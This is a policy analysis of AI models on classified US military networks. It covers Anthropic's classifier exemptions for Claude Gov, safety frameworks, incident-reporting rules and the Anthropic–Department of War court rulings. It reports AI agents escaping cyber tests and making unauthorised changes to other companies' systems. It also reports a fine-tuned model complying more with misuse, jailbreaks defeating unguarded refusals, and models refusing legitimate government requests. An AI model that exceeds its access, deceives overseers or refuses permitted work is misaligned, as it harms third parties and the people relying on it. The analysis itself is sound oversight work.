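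Warren makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which no statute forbids. Anthropic's objection to these weapons is narrower than its objection to mass surveillance. Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. Better models and good tests could resolve that objection, and OpenAI's testing clause also addresses reliability. Mass surveillance becomes more dangerous as models improve, so better technology would not resolve Anthropic's objection to it.

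The law has gaps, especially for purchased data, but supplier policies are an unreliable way to fill them. OpenAI and Google dropped their bans on military work within about a year of each other, and voters had no say in either decision. A statute would bind the department whichever model it used, and Amodei notes that buying Americans' data already faces opposition from both parties in Congress.

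The government's accountability argument also depends on Congress knowing what the department has agreed to, because legislators who cannot read the terms cannot easily judge whether the law needs to go further. Warren asked about the department's AI contracts in March, and in July she wrote that it had disclosed nothing about their substance beyond the words "lawful operational use".

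## Do the companies' frontier safety frameworks cover these deployments?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published promise to apply certain safeguards once its models reach a given level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

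Customers can negotiate the usage policies that restrict them, but a frontier safety framework restricts the developer, so a contract with the Department of War does not release the company from it. The company can still rewrite its framework. Anthropic published nine versions of its own between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

These promises are hardest to keep for biological weapons. The usual safeguards are a classifier that blocks dangerous answers as the model writes them and a team that quickly fixes any weakness. The developer may be unable to supply either on an air-gapped network. Anthropic has dealt with this by openly exempting its classified users.

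### Anthropic's exemption for cleared users

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, requires the company to maintain or improve these safeguards. They include live classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". Anthropic can therefore give some users the model without the classifiers and still comply with the policy. The policy does not name those users or mention government customers among them.

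Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) identifies two large exemptions. One covers up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, and the other covers Claude Gov in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. A few hundred other people had exemptions.

The main Claude Gov model at the time was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some further training. Sonnet 4.5 is an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic gives a derived model the same level as the original. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of the steps needed to acquire a pathogen. Anthropic was nonetheless willing to serve Claude Gov "without classifier guards required" to as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and it noted that millions of people hold Secret or Top Secret clearances. The number who use Claude Gov must be far smaller, since a user also needs access to the right network and an agency that has the model.

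Anthropic's reason is that the government has already vetted these people, keeps vetting them, and allows them access only from approved locations. This resembles a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still has on its website. Under that plan, vetting would serve as a "compensating control" when a partner needed Anthropic to adjust its standard safeguards, and Anthropic would consider the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. For Claude Gov, the government vets the individuals, and it does so to decide whether to trust them with secrets, not whether they need help with virology.

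Elsewhere, Anthropic has since November 2025 granted exemptions in large organisations person by person, to employees who "demonstrably require" them. On a Secret network, by contrast, a logistics officer gets the same unguarded model as a biodefence researcher unless their agency adds its own restrictions.

### What is left to stop a cleared user

Suppose a laboratory technician with a security clearance wants Claude Gov's help to produce a dangerous virus. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. On the commercial service, classifiers would check the answers, and Anthropic could fix any jailbreak it learned of. On the classified network, Anthropic can rely only on the model's tendency to refuse.

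Anthropic has weakened that safeguard too. In February it published alignment results for this Claude Gov model for the first time. The model cooperated at a significantly higher rate with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some cases this went "beyond the behaviors we intended to reduce refusals for", apparently because the effects of the extra training had spread to other requests. Anthropic did not publish the rates or say whether any of the requests concerned biology, and it redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual property. It reported the finding in its chapter on sabotage and considered it not very relevant there. In its published assessment of the safeguards against biological weapons, it discussed Claude Gov only as an exemption from the classifiers.

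By Anthropic's account, stronger refusals would not solve the problem, because many widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them. The technician could read one of these jailbreaks at home and type it in at work.

The remaining safeguards are the user's security clearance, whatever logs the agency keeps, and Claude Gov's risk scores, if anyone reads them. These probably prevent a good deal of misuse. Anthropic is mainly worried about individuals and small groups with limited resources, few of whom hold a clearance. Anyone planning an attack would also take a large risk by asking about it for weeks on their employer's network. But vetting doesn't catch every insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

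Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit a trusted user's exemption. One of its reasons is "ongoing monitoring of usage by trusted customers". The court found that Anthropic cannot do that monitoring on the Department of War's systems, so this reason does not hold for Claude Gov unless the government does the monitoring instead. Anthropic's published text contains no evidence on whether the government does.

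### A gap on Anthropic's own systems

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months, until April, for the contractors who give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of the vendors' checks were too weak for the purpose.

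A security clearance involves much more checking than a vendor's hiring process, so the comparison is imperfect. The episode is more worrying as evidence about detection, because Anthropic missed the gap for most of a year on systems it controlled. In February, while the classifiers were still off, it rated the risk from this kind of weapon as very low. It has since raised that rating to low.

Once Anthropic learned of the fault, it had a model read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If a similar fault affected Claude Gov on a classified network, only the government could run that search.

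### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Under the current policy, probably not. The exemption for trusted users is part of the promise, and Anthropic disclosed how it was using it.

The case for a breach is stronger in the three months before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 reached AWS's Secret cloud in November 2025, when version 2.2 was in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In October 2024, Anthropic had added a rule for deployments to trusted users, which it summarized as requiring "a combination of access controls and monitoring".

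Claude Gov had the access controls. Its monitor, if it worked then as the court later described, produced only risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic arguably met the rule if government staff read those scores and acted on them. If nobody did, producing the scores probably would not count as monitoring.

The current version lists access controls for trusted users without mentioning monitoring, so Claude Gov fits it more easily. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February, and Claude Gov may not have been the reason for the change.

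The exemption becomes harder to defend as models improve. For models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Cleared American officials are backed by such a state, and a developer that cannot see their prompts would struggle to show this about them. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

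### Anthropic's assumption about government reliance

Anthropic's framework also covers sabotage by the model itself, such as Claude skewing its advice to officials to pursue its own goal. In February Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. For governments, it relied mainly on having found no sign that Claude has such goals, and partly on the expectation that governments would make "more limited and restricted use" of its models than Anthropic does. It acknowledged that its limited view of government use made it harder to test for backdoors planted by an adversary.

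Anthropic also listed the assumptions behind its rating, including that no major government relied on Claude in a way that would let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that a government using Claude relied on any language model in this way would put the assessment in doubt.

Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran. Officers may have checked each target independently, in which case Claude's influence could have been small. But the reported use came close enough to Anthropic's condition to justify reassessing the risk, and Anthropic lacked the visibility into the system that it needed to do so. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk to low, but it attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

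### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains nothing about government customers, classified networks or fewer safeguards for vetted users. It mentions governments as bodies to consult or inform, and states as possible attackers.

Google's rules are flexible enough to permit such a deployment anyway. When a model reaches the critical level for biological weapons, Google has to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to allow external release. The safeguards "may include" monitoring, account moderation and patching jailbreaks, so none of these is compulsory. Google also considers scale, because "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk". An air-gapped copy of Gemini for a few hundred analysts would fit that description. GenAI.mil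 is private but not small scale, as it had almost 1.7 million users by July.

Google could therefore install a dangerous model where it cannot monitor it and still comply with its framework, as long as the internal body accepted the risk. Outsiders might never learn of the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with "limited external accountability". Google does aim to tell government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but in a classified deployment the government it warned would also be its customer.

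The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it gives outside users access to a model with High capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. The rule on cyberattacks could cause problems with a military customer, for whom a cyberattack may be a lawful task.

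OpenAI has described its safeguards for classified networks without connecting them to these thresholds. In its February announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "will not deploy without safety guardrails", but it discussed surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions, and did not mention biological misuse or the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the classifiers it runs on classified networks can block dangerous biology. If they can, OpenAI is applying there the kind of safeguard that Anthropic waives.

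OpenAI may clarify this in the next version of its framework. It was preparing that version in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What an outsider would need to know

To judge whether a developer is keeping its promise in a classified cloud, an outsider would need to know:

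- which model runs there, and what level of dangerous capability the developer has assigned to it
- which safeguards run beside it, and whether they block requests or only record them
- how many people can use it without classifiers, and whether anyone checked that they need to
- who reads the alerts, and how quickly they act
- how often this version helps with dangerous biology, compared with the public one

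A developer could publish much of this without revealing what any analyst asked. For the Claude Gov model of February 2026, Anthropic has answered the first point and part of the second. It has also said who qualifies for the exemption, but not how many people use it.

Some people can see more than the public can. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. Outside review is required only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can also demand a review, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web. Even then, Anthropic could withhold anything the law forbids it to share, which would presumably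 include classified details.

Future reports may also leave Claude Gov out. Anthropic has to cover all "publicly deployed" models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. A model that only people with clearances can use does not clearly fit either category. Anthropic can include other models voluntarily, so it could argue that it was not required to include Claude Gov in February.

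## How are misuse and failures detected, reported and handled?

If a developer does not have to cover a classified model in its risk reports, outsiders depend on other rules to learn that something has gone wrong with it. In a security breach, someone reads data or copies a model's weights without permission. In a model failure, the model refuses a proper request, invents a fact or takes an action nobody wanted. In a breach of terms, the customer uses the model for something the contract forbids, even though the model may work perfectly. One event can be more than one of these. For example, hidden instructions in a document might cause a model to send files to an outsider, which is both a model failure and a security breach.

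### Security breaches

In a commercial cloud, the provider often notices a breach first because it monitors its own network and logins. If a thief steals an official's password and reads a month of the agency's prompts, the provider can block the account, use its logs to work out what the thief saw, and notify the agency. The model doesn't have to be changed, and its developer may not be involved.

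The technical work is similar on a classified network, but only cleared staff of the department, the provider or the integrator can do it. The developer's weights are stored on that network, and a thief who copied them could run the model anywhere and train away its refusals. A developer with no access to the network would learn of the theft only if somebody told it.

The Department of War has audited the Claude models it already had for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", according to a March 2026 declaration by Emil Michael. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, by August, the government had not claimed that the audit found any wrongdoing.

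### Model failures

Most security tools can't distinguish a wrong answer from ordinary traffic, so someone has to judge the content. In a commercial service, the developer may be able to search stored conversations for a fault once it knows what to look for. On the department's classified systems, Anthropic depends on users to notice problems and on the department or its contractors to report them.

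Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations over its usage policy, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This may mean that Claude worked well, but a company that cannot see the prompts cannot tell whether a model rarely fails or its failures go unreported. Users will probably notice a refusal, as they did at the CDC, but they can easily miss an invented detail in a long intelligence summary.

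An agency can contain a failure without the developer's help by taking the model off the task or switching it off. Doing so is more urgent when the model is an agent that can run commands. An air gap would keep a runaway agent off the public internet, but the agent might still reach other machines on the classified network.

### Breaches of terms

If a commercial customer breaks the usage policy, the developer or cloud provider may detect it with a classifier, then block the requests or suspend the account. The customer can correct this by stopping the forbidden work.

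Anthropic would learn of a forbidden use on the department's systems only from the department, an integrator, an employee who reports it, or a journalist. Even then, the department may argue that the terms allowed the use, and the evidence may be classified. Anthropic could contain the misuse only if the department agreed to stop it.

### Which incidents must be reported?

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
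|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | An actual or likely effect on the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data | 15 minutes to one business day, depending on the service and severity | FedRAMP and affected agencies |
| Defence acquisition clause on cyber incidents | A cyber incident affecting a contractor's system that holds controlled defence information, or the information itself | 72 hours after discovery | Department of War |
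| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A new state office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

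FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* sets the shortest reporting deadline. Providers of Class D services, the class nearest to the old High grade, have 15 minutes to report an incident that is likely to disrupt at least one agency. They must then send updates every three hours until they resolve the incident. The 15 minutes start only after the provider decides that the incident is reportable. It must decide "promptly", but the first report may still come well over 15 minutes after the breach.

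Providers certified under FedRAMP's older process have until 2027 to switch. An earlier FedRAMP procedure gives them one hour to report a suspected or confirmed incident, including one that makes a service unavailable. The new test leaves out availability, so an outage that only cut off an agency's access to its model for a day would not require a report under the new rule.

Whether a provider must report an incident under FedRAMP depends on what happens to the data, whatever the cause. If an AI agent deleted an agency's case files, that would damage their integrity, and the provider would have to report it. If officials used the same agent to profile Americans in breach of the contract, the agency's data could stay private and intact, in which case FedRAMP wouldn't require a report. FedRAMP covers only unclassified services.

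The defence acquisition clause DFARS 252.204-7012, which protects controlled unclassified information, requires contractors to report cyber incidents and preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days. Separate industrial security rules require cleared contractors to report cyber incidents on their classified systems immediately. These reports go to the department and concern attacks on systems. Neither the clause nor the security rules would require a contractor to tell Anthropic if the department broke Anthropic's usage policy.

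California's law applies to the developer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
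- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawful military operation would not count, however many people it killed. The definitions of weight theft and loss of control do not contain this exclusion, so if a model on a classified network escaped its operators' control and somebody died, its developer might owe California a report. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which it may never do, and federal secrecy law would limit what it could tell a state office.

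California's list of four reportable incidents does not include a breach of terms. If the department used OpenAI's model to track Americans with purchased data, that would probably break the published contract, but OpenAI would have to report it to the state only if it also led to one of the listed incidents.

New York's law requires disclosure within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the 24-hour duty for imminent danger. The two states define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so New York presumably excludes lawful federal activity too.

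New York's governor said in her signing statement for the original RAISE Act that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge of an incident when an unaffiliated party had modified the model (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This does not help a developer that never hears of the incident, and it may not apply to a classified copy, which may be unmodified.

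### The question about the Maduro raid

Without a reporting duty or monitoring, a developer that wants to know how a customer used its model has to ask. Anthropic seems to have asked after the US military used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026.

Soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. A department official told Fox News that the way the question came up alarmed the Palantir executive, who informed the Pentagon.

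Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported the government's version on 13 February. A senior administration official said Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which caused "real concerns" in the department that the company might disapprove. Two days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official as saying that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership.

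Michael later said on a podcast that he had wondered "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight, leaving troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). He took the matter to Hegseth. Michael called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realised how much they depended on one software supplier.

Anthropic described the inquiry as routine. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with industry partners outside routine technical conversations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal account that the employee asked how Claude had been deployed. In the government's account, the employee asked whether Claude had been used.

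Anthropic's spokesman told the Journal that every use of Claude had to comply with the company's usage policies. "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance," he said, in a statement that Pirate Wires quotes. That work would obviously include asking an integrator what happened, but Anthropic has not publicly said that this was why its employee asked.

Officials often mentioned the raid together with another disputed exchange. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile. The official said Amodei replied that the department could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence uses.

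The court record confirms less about the Palantir conversation than the press has reported. In his March memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later said he meant a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a vendor of operational support software. The judge did not name the vendor or the operation, but the description fits Palantir and the raid.

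The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the administrative record of why the executive asked the question. The executive might have doubted Claude's ability to do the task or had legal, moral or other concerns. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government also did not dispute that Amodei had told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use.

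The department complained that Anthropic had asked about the use, which Michael's memorandum described as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms. It did not accuse Anthropic of blocking anything. A Palantir executive claimed the question sounded disapproving, but that account reached reporters through anonymous officials, so it is weak evidence of what the Anthropic employee meant.

The department did have reason to worry about relying on a single supplier, because a company that disliked an operation could decline to provide its next model. Anthropic could not have caused the shutdown that Michael feared, but the model might still refuse a request during a fight. That risk came from the model's training, and a conversation with Palantir did not change it. The department could reduce the risk by testing the model on the work planned for it.

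The government later cited the question as a reason for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the California judge rejected. Other developers may still conclude that they could lose a customer by asking about an operation. Integrators also have a reason to keep quiet, because they need the department's business. If a use broke the terms, the developer might therefore first learn of it from the press, or might never find out.

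### Correcting a model behind an air gap

If somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the developer of a hosted service can update a classifier to recognise it, perhaps within hours. Protecting Claude Gov against it requires a replacement model, which the department has to test and approve. The department cannot simply rely on tests of the old model, because new training may have changed other behaviour too.

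If Anthropic needed a month to train a correction and delivery took another 35 days, as it did for GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's classified clouds, the weakness would remain until early May. This is an illustration, and an urgent correction might arrive sooner.

While it waits, the department or its integrator could reduce the danger by adding a filter, rewriting the standing instructions, or limiting the model to fewer users. The department could also withdraw the model, but that becomes difficult once many systems depend on it. In March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, but some classified work still used Claude after that period ended. The delay was partly legal, because a court had suspended the designation in late March.

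OpenAI's design could make repairs faster, if its classifier updates cross the air gap quickly.

A static model is useful to a military customer because no update will change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, whereas a badly designed classifier update could block legitimate work for every user. But the department's distrust of Anthropic makes corrections harder. Repairing Claude's weights means delivering a new model, and a department that fears secret changes before delivery may prefer to keep the old model and its known weakness.

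### The White House talks of August 2026

The White House discussed new safety measures with developers in August 2026 because a series of AI agents had escaped from tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems, and Meta became the third company to do so that week. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test because of a mistake by Irregular, an outside company. The model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service and made unauthorised changes to that company's systems.

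White House cyber officials had prepared a framework under which developers would voluntarily submit new frontier models for government testing before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the officials discussed it on 4 August with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also names Microsoft and reports that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

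Semafor reported that the government wanted the most powerful models 30 days before release and would assess their cybersecurity risks. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says the review process is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests the government runs, what counts as a failure, or what happens to a model that fails. Semafor's commentator suspected there was little to hide yet because the government was still working out how to evaluate these models.

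The public descriptions cover testing before release. They mention no duty to report incidents after deployment and no procedure for repairing a copy on a classified network. Such testing might find a dangerous ability, but it would not reveal how an agency later used the model.

In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a plan aimed more directly at government use, which would make the Pentagon safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. It is unclear whether the August framework replaced that proposal. If the proposal went ahead, the Pentagon would test models for other agencies while also being one of the largest customers for those models.

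## What did the Anthropic dispute with the Department of War decide?

For now, the Department of War may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it because Anthropic refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided this 2–1 on 25 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, a district judge in California had ruled that the government illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Both rulings stand because they concern separate designations under separate statutes. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

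### From contract talks to a ban

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording, which later became evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

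Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

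More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to make the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer its airline customers' emails.

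The department prepared its formal paperwork after the orders. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day later. Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products to be removed within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contractors.

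Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's order. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the day the order was issued, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two statutes, two courts

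Hegseth used two statutory powers at once. Congress created the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried in 2010 that a global technology industry left the defence department open to attacks through its suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define supply chain risk in similar terms, but the 2018 definition is broader in several places.

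| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary, for the department's purchases | The head of an agency |
| Systems protected | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
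| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

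Anthropic filed cases in both the California court and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713 (last row of the table). The California judge therefore could not review that designation.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Suspends both orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation | |
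| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 19 May | | Hears oral argument |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Rules for the department |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The ruling left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts, but civilian agencies could use it again under the California injunction, MeriTalk reported.

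### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy of Claude. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer the government was warning of "model poisoning", its term for secret changes to a future version. Lin treated the government's shifting explanations as a sign that none of them was the real reason.

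The judge found from what the officials had written that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

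The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic had kept the same two bans for two years, and in that time the department granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Second, the government had told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its rights under the contract. If so, signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

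The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth's ultimatum did offer Anthropic a way to avoid the threatened action, which was to accept one contract term by a deadline. The evidence fits a government that wanted the term and also resented the publicity.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because the company stood to lose its reputation and its right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the department had listed as a "Chinese military company". A hearing could well have changed the outcome, since Anthropic could have corrected the memorandum's mistake about access.

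Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks when it wrote section 3252, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that the statute would no longer limit the secretary at all if he could treat a supplier as a potential adversary for asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The letters to Congress contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

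Lin cancelled both the designation and Hegseth's order, and granted a permanent injunction. She wrote that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and did not order it to use Claude. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had shown doubts at the argument in May, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

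The majority began by interpreting two verbs in section 4713. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains this interpretation; CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny its function. The court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

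The majority then applied this to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, these had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The refusals at the CDC fit that description. More recently, a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

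The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch". It answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department can keep an old copy that nobody can tamper with, but it will eventually want a better version, which Anthropic will have trained.

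This is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because an officer whose request fails during an operation faces the same problem whether the developer acted from malice or from principle.

The inference from those refusals to Anthropic's two bans is weaker. The CDC's refusals had nothing to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, and the bans were only contract terms. The refusals are relevant to the bans only if Anthropic might train the bans into a later version of its model and the department's tests would miss it. That could happen with any developer's model.

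The majority also excused Hegseth for not using less intrusive measures. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the cost and delay of asking each prime contractor about every possible use of Claude.

Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. The department sent a fuller notice with supporting documents on 19 March, considered Anthropic's reply, and refused on 3 June to change its decision, so the majority held that any mistake about the earlier notice did no harm. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety as free speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

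### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at oral argument, Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her dissent, she argued that the words around "manipulate", above all "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit it to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also argued that the legislative history shows Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

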